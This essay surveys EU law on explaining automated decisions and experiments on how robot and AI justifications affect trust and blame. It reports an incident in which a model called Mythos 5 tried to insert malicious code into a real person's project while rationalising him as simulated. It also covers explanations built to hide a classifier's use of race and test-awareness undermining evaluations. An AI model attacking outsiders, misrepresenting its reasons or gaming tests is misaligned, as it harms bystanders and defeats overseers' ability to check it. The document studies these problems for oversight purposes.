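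In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found that this did not explain her score. An expert appointed later thought she should receive the data and formula behind the score, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

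On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. An organisation that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

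The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation. If a company cited late payments when its software had used the woman's postcode, it would breach this duty, however convincing she found the answer. But a company can fulfil the duty by accurately describing a bad rule, since it doesn't have to show that the decision was right. It has to give her information she can use to challenge it.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As agentliability-eu's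 *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not the one that built it. This again is a right to an account of the decision, not to a defence of it. (The Act's rules on human oversight concern the people who supervise a system.)

As of December 2026, Article 86 has formally applied for four months but probably helps few people. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date but postponed the main requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in another chapter.

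However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to give a system's user the information needed for an explanation. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, a bank could therefore keep using its present scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The bank would still owe the information that the GDPR requires if the system's decisions were fully automated.

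Tajouri and colleagues see a gap in these laws because neither explicitly requires a justification. Other laws, such as EU equality law, fill part of this gap. Under EU equality law, an employer whose apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If the company with the address filter excluded mostly people from one ethnic group, it would have to show this in court, even if every rejected applicant had believed the company's story about community ties.

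## Do justifications change how people blame and trust a robot?

If the Path Model of Blame is right, a robot that justifies its choice well should receive less blame than one that only describes what produced the choice. Malle and Phillips tested this in 2023 with robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and failing to act could both violate a norm. According to *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), justifications based on normative principles preserved trust and reduced blame, unlike correct causal explanations. Malle and Phillips also wrote a later paper, *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement* (2025).

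In other experiments, a robot's account of its own behavior left trust unchanged or even lowered it. Such an account can reduce blame for what the robot has already done without making people willing to rely on it next time. Someone who learns that a delivery robot broke a vase because its gripper was faulty might stop blaming the robot but still not let it carry another vase.

Many researchers also divide trust into three parts. Ability means having the skills the task requires, benevolence means caring about the interests of the person relying on you, and integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

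### Admitting an error or defending a choice

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military missions. The students had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible, following a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner later explained what had happened.

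On one mission, the partner admitted an error. It said "I failed to advise you correctly", acknowledged that this had put the student in danger, and added "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive". On the other mission, it defended its choice by saying "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving". It again acknowledged the danger, but said they "were losing time". The students rated the partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

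| Account | Part of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, its ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly, and the last two almost returned to their original levels. After it defended its choice, only ability rose significantly, while integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further (p = .002). The students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice than when it had made a mistake.

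The partner had just told the students that it would expose them to danger to save time, so they had good reason to think it cared less about their safety. The fall in perceived benevolence therefore doesn't mean that the choice account failed as an explanation. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that people need an accurate idea of a partner's priorities and that lower trust can be an appropriate response.

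The rise in perceived ability after the error account is harder to defend, because a partner whose sensor is too weak to detect one explosive may well miss the next. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission of fault worked as an apology. They also found that some students thought of the sensor as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. Some of the recovery may have come with time, as the students walked on without another explosion. The study cannot rule this out because every group received an account.

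The two accounts differ in more than whether the partner made a choice, because the partner admits to doing something wrong only in the error account. If the partner had said that it chose the quickest route and regretted doing so, we could tell whether the students objected to the choice itself or to the lack of an apology.

The results were much the same for the human and the robot. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, partly because of earlier research on the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In that research, people blamed humans for diverting the trolley and robots for failing to. If people hold robots to different norms, a justification that works for a human might not work for a robot. The results may have been similar partly because both partners in the missions were characters on a screen, which may have made them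 seem more alike than a real soldier and a real robot.

A navigation experiment by Bai and Chen had results similar to those of the missions. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot in the experiment departed from a person's directions and then blamed outside circumstances, its own lack of ability or its own lack of integrity. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a lack of integrity. A manufacturer that wanted only to preserve trust would therefore have an incentive to make its robots describe their choices as accidents.

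### Helping someone else first

A robot can also help trust recover by defending its choice. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that they could only put out together, and it refused to come immediately. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read "I can't come to help you right now", followed by "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first". In both versions the robot was helping someone evacuate and came back after 30 seconds.

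The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game. Among those who read "I'm busy", average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and recovered only to 6.21 by the end. Among those who learned about the evacuation, it fell almost as far, from 7.95 to 4.74, but recovered to 7.89. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .026). Giving the reason at the moment of refusal therefore did little to prevent the initial loss of trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that the players may have reacted emotionally to the refusal before they considered the reason.

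A longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the group that read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 in the group that got a reason. Only the first fall was statistically significant, which Webb and colleagues emphasise, but the two differ by just 0.56 points. On separate questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who got a reason and fell among the others.

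"I'm busy" is also a poor comparison for testing justifications, because it is curt and gives the player almost no information. A longer causal explanation, such as "My task planner assigned me to another room," might have restored trust just as well. The experiment therefore shows that a specific reason can restore trust better than a curt reply, but not that the reason worked because it appealed to a norm.

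Like the robot in the military missions, this one put something ahead of the person it was working with. But it delayed its help by half a minute to get someone out of a burning building, a priority most people would accept, whereas the military robot risked its partner's life to save time. The games and questionnaires were too different to compare directly, but it is hardly surprising that people welcomed the rescue as a reason more than saving time.

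A robot's actions after it breaks trust can also matter. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust and tried to repair it each time with a message. Moral violations did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective repair strategy. The robot's return may likewise explain why trust partly recovered in the firefighting game, even among players who had only read "I'm busy".

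### Justifications that people supply themselves

People can also think of a justification when the robot offers none. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone:

- A care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her that he will be home soon.
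- A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video while a guest, Alex, is staying there. Alex has read about recent robberies in the area.
- A robot in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, carry a couch and says "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", although it can't feel anything. Anita is concerned and finds someone else to help her.

The participants first rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive they found it. They then answered the question "How would you justify what the robot did?" The researchers counted how many gave one of the common justifications for each story, and how many said the behaviour could not be justified.

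| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave a common justification | Said it was unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 98 of 169 | 10 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 38 of 161 | 58 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 45 of 166 | 38 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. The obvious explanation is that the lie protected Maria from grief, whereas making friends with a colleague is a weaker reason to deceive her. Most of the common justifications for the lie mentioned preventing harm or sparing Maria's feelings. But the experiment can't show that thinking of a justification made participants more approving, because the stories differ in many other ways and participants gave their ratings before anyone asked them for a justification.

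The justifications for the secret recording are more worrying. Twenty-three people justified it by citing robberies or safety, and another 15 by citing the need to check the robot's cleaning. The story gives no reason for the recording. These people took a plausible purpose, in some cases from the mention of robberies, and used it to defend what the owner might have intended as spying on guests. The question asked for a justification, so they may not have believed the ones they gave. But their answers show how easily people can connect a respectable norm to an act without any evidence that the norm influenced it.

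The participants also said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. In the story about the recording, 111 named the owner or manager of the property, and 32 said that nobody else was involved. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters thought the robot alone had been deceptive. If people hold the owner responsible for the recording, a justification from the robot may do little to change whom they blame.

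### Which reasons people want to hear

Sometimes a robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse a command. Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which a man or woman tells Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabby, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants knew beforehand that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible.

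Each participant saw three of the nine possible commands, with four refusals for each. One refusal was only "I cannot do that." Another cited a norm, for example that throwing the coffee would "cause harm to gabby and that would be really wrong". A third cited the robot's limited capacity, giving a 10, 50 or 100 per cent chance that it would fail. The fourth gave both reasons.

Participants made 291 choices between the refusals. They preferred refusals citing the norm alone 132 times, both the norm and the robot's capacity 126 times, no reason 20 times, and capacity alone 13 times. Neither the wrongness nor the difficulty of the command affected these preferences. Some who preferred the norm alone thought the robot's throwing ability should not affect whether it throws liquid at people. Some who preferred both reasons hoped to learn what the robot could do, or thought mentioning its limits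 would discourage people from asking again.

Hanson and colleagues point out that each reason can mislead if the robot gives it alone. If the robot mentions only its weak throwing arm, people may infer that a stronger robot would throw the coffee. If it mentions only the harm to Gabby, they may infer that it could throw accurately. The first mistake matters most to someone who wants to know the robot's priorities, because they couldn't tell from its refusal what it would do after an upgrade.

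However, the experiment measured which answer people preferred, not whether it made them trust the robot more or blame it less. It also didn't establish which consideration had stopped the robot. If Nao had refused only because it couldn't throw, the popular answer about harm would have been a rationalisation, and the videos wouldn't have revealed this. The norm was also easy to share. Even for the empty cup, participants rated the command's wrongness at 4.7 out of 7 on average. We can't tell from these cases how people would react to a refusal based on a norm they reject.

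### When the robot's stated rule makes little difference

Citing a norm doesn't always affect people's judgments. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, first asked 348 people to explain a robot's or a human's actions in moral dilemmas. From the answers they derived five general rules: advance yourself, advance others, do what is good, do what is logical and do what is normal.

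They then showed 410 people videos of Ray, a humanoid robot, describing its "primary rule" for dealing with people. Depending on the group, Ray said it did whatever helped itself, helped others, was logical, was good or was normal. Everyone then heard Ray describe the same seven incidents, six of which both upheld and violated some moral value. In one, it harmed someone to protect its friends. Participants rated each action from extremely bad to extremely good, and rated how responsible Ray was for it.

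The rule had no significant overall effect on ratings of goodness (p = .103) or responsibility (p = .599). It also didn't significantly affect how trustworthy Ray seemed (p = .531) or whether people said they trusted it (p = .200). People trusted a robot that claimed to help itself about as much as one that claimed to help others.

In one possible exception, people who had heard Ray say it helped others rated its harmful act at 3.30 out of 7, compared with 4.29 among those who heard the self-interested rule and 4.30 among those who heard the logical one. Perhaps they judged Ray by the standard it had stated. But the comparisons between individual groups were not significant, and with so many tests, some difference was likely to appear by chance.

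Banks and Koban repeated the experiment with 76 students who met Ray in person, before the COVID-19 pandemic cut the study short. They again found almost no effect. In one incident, Ray freed a child from a bully's trap and put the bully in it. Students who had heard that Ray did what was normal held it less responsible for this, but here too the comparisons between groups were not significant.

One likely reason for these results is that many participants hadn't taken in the rule. Only 66 per cent of the online participants could pick it from a list straight after hearing it, and only 51 per cent of the students could do so at the end of their session. Banks and Koban also suggest that participants' existing ideas about robots outweighed one short statement, and that participants may not have considered the robot a credible source on its own behaviour.

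The rules were also too general to justify any particular act. "I do whatever is good" doesn't explain why protecting friends should outweigh harming someone else. By contrast, when the robot in the firefighting game mentioned the evacuation, the player learned what had outweighed their request and could judge whether it should have.

### Reasons that are hard to believe

A robot may also give a specific reason that people don't believe it could have. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 292 Americans imagined meeting a person or a Nao robot carrying a container of cookies. The stranger said it had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over, then offered the participant one. In half the cases, it added, "I'll pay you 2 dollars if you eat it".

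People who receive a strangely generous offer often imagine "phantom costs", such as hidden motives or risks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. The average was 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. Participants who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the stranger more and were more willing to eat the cookie.

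Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility without varying it, so they can't show that implausible reasons cause distrust. Participants rated the story after deciding whether to eat the cookie and rating the stranger's intentions, so those who were already suspicious may have judged it more harshly. Plausibility was related about equally to trust in the robot's morals and trust in its performance, although the researchers had expected a stronger link with morals.

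If implausible reasons do reduce trust, people have some protection against absurd stories, but not against false ones that sound reasonable. A robot could have said that a bakery had hired it to hand out samples, and most people would probably have found that easier to believe, whether or not it was true.

### Following advice without trusting the adviser

People's behaviour can also differ from what they say about trust. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice about future choices, not accounts of past ones. They assigned 62 US military cadets to work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one.

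The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Twenty cadets with a robot adviser and ten with a human adviser changed their answers, just under half of each group.

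The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again. Every cadet who changed their answer at this stage moved towards protecting civilians. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer, but overall the cadets ended up slightly more protective of civilians than at the start.

Some cadets in the robot group were dismissive of their adviser. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Yet cadets in this group changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser. Few cadets in either group said they had simply followed the advice, and most explained their choices by the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers. An adviser may thus influence a person's decision by drawing attention to one consideration, even if the person does not regard the adviser as a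 moral authority.

No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The second recommendation was also closer to what most of them had originally preferred, which probably made it easier to follow. Still, most of the cadets who changed their answers after the first recommendation changed them again after the second, even though the adviser had reversed its priorities without giving any new facts. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing values together instead of promoting one at a time.

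### Why the results differ

The robots gave different kinds of reasons. One said it was going to evacuate someone, which appeals to a norm that almost everyone accepts, and the player could see why this came before the fire. Another said it was saving time on a military mission. That also appeals to a norm, since the experimenters had told the students to be quick, but it revealed a motive that put the students' safety second. People can understand such a reason and still trust the robot less because of it.

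The conclusion also depends on what the researchers measured. Defending the choice would have looked like a successful way to repair trust if Kox and colleagues had asked only about ability, and harmful if they had asked only about benevolence. The trust question Kasenberg and colleagues asked about the shopping robot came closest to measuring integrity, and a robot can seem principled even to someone who thinks it doesn't care about them.

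Few of these experiments measured blame directly. Malle and Phillips did, but Rosero and colleagues measured approval, and Banks and Koban measured goodness and responsibility. Responsibility differs from blame because someone can be fully responsible for a good act. Evidence that a justification restores trust is also not enough to show that it reduces blame, or vice versa.

The comparison also matters, as it did with the shopping robot's answers. The reason in the firefighting game was compared only with "I'm busy", whereas the defence of the quick route was compared with what amounted to an apology.

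### Can people tell good priorities from bad ones?

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a robot with sound priorities from one with flawed priorities. The students on the military missions reacted to a priority they disliked, but the robot had stated it openly. They never met a robot that defended a choice made with better priorities, so we don't know how well their ratings would have reflected the difference.

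Banks and Koban came closest to varying a robot's priorities, since a robot that always helps itself should worry people more than one that always helps others. But they varied only the rule that their robot, Ray, said it followed. Ray described the same actions in every case, so participants could not compare a better robot with a worse one.

The firefighting game could be adapted to test this. Suppose one robot leaves its partner only to save someone in danger, while another leaves whenever anyone else calls, even if the caller only wants a bag fetched. During the evacuation, both could truthfully say they needed to help someone leave the building first. The researchers could ask players what their robot would do if a bystander wanted a bag while the player was surrounded by fire. If trust recovered equally for both robots but players couldn't predict whether their own would leave them,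 the justification would have restored trust without helping players understand their robot's priorities.

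## Can a persuasive justification hide flawed priorities?

A good justification can persuade people to accept one choice without telling them how the machine will choose next time. Arnold and colleagues called talk of norms crass and manipulative when it has no connection with how a robot chooses. They also warn that justifications "could invite the use of justificatory language to rationalize behavior", whether or not the robot gives priority to the norms that matter most. An overseer, who is responsible for catching and correcting the machine's mistakes, might then hear a good reason after every choice and never discover that its priorities were wrong.

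### Three robots with the same answer

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver adrenaline to a patient in intensive care and a painkiller to a patient on a general ward who has been waiting for over an hour. The robot goes to intensive care first. When the ward patient complains, it replies that patients in intensive care come first. Most people would accept this justification, but robots with very different priorities could give the same one.

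One robot goes to the nearest destination first. Its manufacturer has added a ready-made sentence about intensive care, which the robot says whenever someone complains about a delivery there. The norm cited in that sentence plays no part in the robot's choice. If the general ward had been nearer, the painkiller would have arrived first and the adrenaline second.

Another robot adds up points. It gives a delivery 3 points for going to intensive care, 5 if a senior doctor ordered it and 4 if the patient has waited for over an hour. The adrenaline is going to intensive care and a senior doctor ordered it, so it scores 8. The painkiller scores 4 because its patient has waited for over an hour. The adrenaline would still have won by 5 to 4 without the intensive care points, but it would have lost by 3 to 4 without the points for the senior doctor. The norm about intensive care therefore added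 to the score, but the doctor's seniority determined the choice. This is harder to detect than the ready-made sentence, because an engineer who searched the software for the cited norm would find it.

A third robot really does always put intensive care first. It truthfully names the norm that decided its choice, and the choice was right. But the same robot would take vitamins to intensive care while a ward patient with a severe allergic reaction waited for adrenaline. Its rule usually works because patients in intensive care are usually in more danger than other patients. Like the shopping robot with reversed priorities, it reports a bad ranking truthfully. The shopping robot's owner had a reason to object because the robot was defending a theft, but nobody has a reason to object to the delivery of adrenaline.

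An engineer could catch the nearest-first robot and the points robot by comparing their answers with their software. The strict robot would pass that check because its answer is true. To find its flaw, someone has to think of a case where its rule gives the wrong result.

### How much should a good justification reassure an overseer?

An overseer may learn little from a persuasive justification. Suppose a company runs 1,000 hospital robots, and 100 of them have flawed priorities. When asked to justify a choice, 95 per cent of the sound robots and 90 per cent of the flawed ones do so persuasively. The overseer then hears persuasive justifications from 855 sound robots and 90 flawed ones. About 9.5 per cent of these 945 robots are flawed, compared with 10 per cent of all the robots.

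Now suppose the overseer gives each robot a test case in which sound and flawed rankings lead to different choices, such as vitamins for intensive care and adrenaline for the ward. If 95 per cent of the sound robots and 20 per cent of the flawed ones pass, the result is much more informative.

| What the overseer observes | Sound robots | Flawed robots | Chance that such a robot is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
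| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| A persuasive justification | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| An unpersuasive justification | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| A pass in the test case | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| A failure in the test case | 45 | 80 | 64% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds of a flaw after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if flawed) ÷ P(evidence if sound)

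The odds that the machine's priorities are flawed start at 1 to 9. A persuasive justification multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, which is nearly 1, so they barely change. A failed test multiplies the starting odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, which raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent.

A persuasive justification is therefore evidence against a flaw only to the extent that flawed robots find it harder to give one than sound robots do. If only half of the flawed robots could give one, a persuasive justification would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 5.5 per cent.

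A nearly uninformative justification does no harm if the overseer tests every robot, which would catch 80 of the 100 flawed ones. But suppose the overseer is busy and tests only the 55 robots whose justifications were unpersuasive. Ten of those are flawed, and if they fail the test as often as other flawed robots do, the overseer will catch eight. The overseer saves 945 tests but misses 72 flawed robots that those tests would have found.

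These results depend on the assumption that flawed robots can justify themselves almost as well as sound ones. Experiments on misleading explanations give some idea of whether that assumption is realistic.

### Do misleading explanations win people over?

In *How do I fool you?*, an early experiment on bail, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that used race, gender and other factors to predict which defendants would be risky to release. They then had an algorithm explain the classifier as a short list of if-then rules. The algorithm had to leave out race and gender and favour factors that experts would expect to see, such as previous time in jail, even if the classifier did not use them.

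Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's actual rules. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, which is a good standard, but they were applying it to false information.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the overseer can't always catch such an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the classifier does. They measure an explanation's fidelity, which in the simplest version is the share of cases in which it gives the same result as the classifier. Suppose that, in the available records, every defendant of one race rents a home and every defendant of another race owns one. A classifier that uses race and an explanation that mentions only home ownership could then agree about every defendant, so the explanation would have perfect fidelity and still conceal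 the use of race.

Real data are seldom so neat, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. Let L(E, B) be the share of cases in which the best available explanation, E, disagrees with the classifier, B. Let ε_R be the share in which the best classifier without race or gender disagrees with B. Let ε_A be the extra disagreement that results from having to explain that second classifier without mentioning race or gender. If people will accept an explanation that disagrees with B in up to a share ε₊ of cases, a misleading one will pass whenever

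L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

For example, if the three quantities on the left are 3, 4 and 1 per cent, the total is 12 per cent. An overseer who tolerates that much disagreement could accept an explanation that omits race and gender. The better the other factors stand in for race, the smaller ε_R becomes, and the easier it is to hide the use of race. Such an explanation is like the ready-made sentence in the hospital example, because the factors it cites may have played no part in the decision.

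The experts on bail saw lists of rules, but most people now get explanations from AI systems in ordinary sentences. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested more than 200 people with explanations written by language models. Some explanations accompanied correct answers, and others were designed to make wrong answers convincing. Participants reported nearly identical trust in both. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system.

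Explanations of wrong answers were most persuasive when they resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and a style of reasoning suited to the subject. People were more easily misled on difficult questions, and more in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. This evidence is the best support for the assumption that flawed robots can be nearly as persuasive as sound ones, but it concerns wrong answers, and a robot with flawed priorities may have all its facts right.

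Misleading explanations can also change what people believe. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them, sometimes wrongly, whether each headline was true, and they could revise their ratings. Some people got only the verdict, while others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an older language model that the researchers had prompted to argue for either side.

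An AI's wrong verdict, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. So people were responding to the AI's reasons as well as its verdict.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it may not mean that lies are inherently more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it, so an honest explanation will often have less room to change a rating.

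People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. This is a reason to doubt that an overseer's experience is enough protection, though the researchers measured only how much people thought they knew.

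A robot can talk people out of an answer they worked out themselves. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with Furhat, a social robot. The students knew this kind of problem from class, and during the session each of them produced evidence for the correct solution to its critical part. The robot then proposed a wrong solution and argued for it. Three students agreed at once, 11 agreed after a debate, and eight did not agree.

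Students who gave in after the debate seemed to become more uncertain and more trusting of the robot's information at the same time. The study was small and exploratory, and had no group that debated with a person or with a robot that was right, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the robot. But the students had the evidence in front of them, which put them in a better position than many overseers. An overseer who asks a robot why it chose something may have only its answer to judge by.

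### When a language model's reasons and actions diverge

Language models can write a plausible reason for almost any choice, and the mismatched rationales in *Follow the Norm* show that the reason need not fit the action. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

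In the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, from just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

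With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

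An overseer who had asked Mythos 5 the question would therefore have heard the right moral judgment but learned very little about what the model was going to do. The model's belief about the maintainer may still have affected its actions. It may have treated the maintainer as real when answering the question and as simulated when working on the task.

Models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured that conclusion. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent, it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one. This argument is circular, because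 it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. It also uses the respectable norm against harming uninvolved people to argue for attacking one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". If the model had only been careless, some of its mistakes would probably have pointed the other way. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they accept that their evidence is indirect because they lack information about its training. They counted the invalid justifications in the model's answers to questions, not in its reasoning during the attack. A preliminary analysis of the reasoning behind those answers found similar patterns. Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning in other incidents, in which its Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet.

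Reasons can also mislead by omission. When models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In the remaining attacks, the written reasoning left out the strongest consideration against attacking, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had ignored it or had weighed it without writing it down.

Test cases are also fallible, because a model may recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while later Anthropic models rarely or never did. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they acted as intended, so the researchers can't say whether the models' priorities had improved. Suppose flawed hospital robots could recognise the vitamin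 test, so that 80 per cent of them passed it instead of 20 per cent. A robot that passed would then have an 8.6 per cent chance of being flawed, only slightly lower than if it had given a persuasive justification.

### How a justification can expose a machine

A justification can also make flawed priorities easier to find. Arnold and colleagues point out that when a robot relates its task to a principle, it makes a claim about how it works. An explanation of what it is doing also implies commitments about what it will do next, and people can check both the claim and the commitments.

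After the hospital robot has told a ward patient that intensive care comes first, the staff expect it to follow that rule. The nearest-first robot will break this rule as soon as a ward is nearer than intensive care. The points robot will break it when a senior doctor orders something for a ward patient who has been waiting. The strict robot will follow it, but because it has stated the rule, a nurse can ask whether the rule applies to vitamins and may discover the problem before anyone is hurt.

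This benefit depends on the robot citing a norm definite enough to exclude some choices, such as "Patients in intensive care come first." "I do what is best for patients" excludes almost nothing. Someone also has to remember what the robot said. The patient who heard the justification will probably not be there for the next conflict, and a robot that cites a different norm to each patient could contradict itself for months before anyone compared its answers. Because we can't count on a machine to keep to its stated reasons, as Peters argued, the overseer has to compare them.

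Stated reasons can even reveal a danger that a machine's conduct does not. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 looked slightly safer by conduct alone, since it never tried to deliver malicious code and Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent of runs. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found that Opus 5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A model that refrains only because an attack is difficult may well go ahead when it becomes easier. The researchers could not independently verify the reasoning, but they say it was crucial to understanding the incident.

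People also resist some bad explanations. In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues compared deceptive explanations that logically supported the AI's verdict with deceptive explanations that only appeared to support it. People rated their belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation was illogical than when it was logical. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell sharply when an explanation's style did not suit its subject. In the case of the robot with the leftover cookies, people were wary of a story they found implausible.

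But people may be reacting to how well an explanation is constructed rather than whether it is true. Danry and colleagues found no significant protection when illogical explanations were used to discredit true headlines. A manufacturer can also fix a robot's clumsy style without fixing the priorities behind it. The strict hospital robot's answer contains nothing suspicious. In the invented numbers, an unpersuasive justification raised the chance of a flaw from 10 to 18 per cent, but only ten of the 100 flawed robots gave one.

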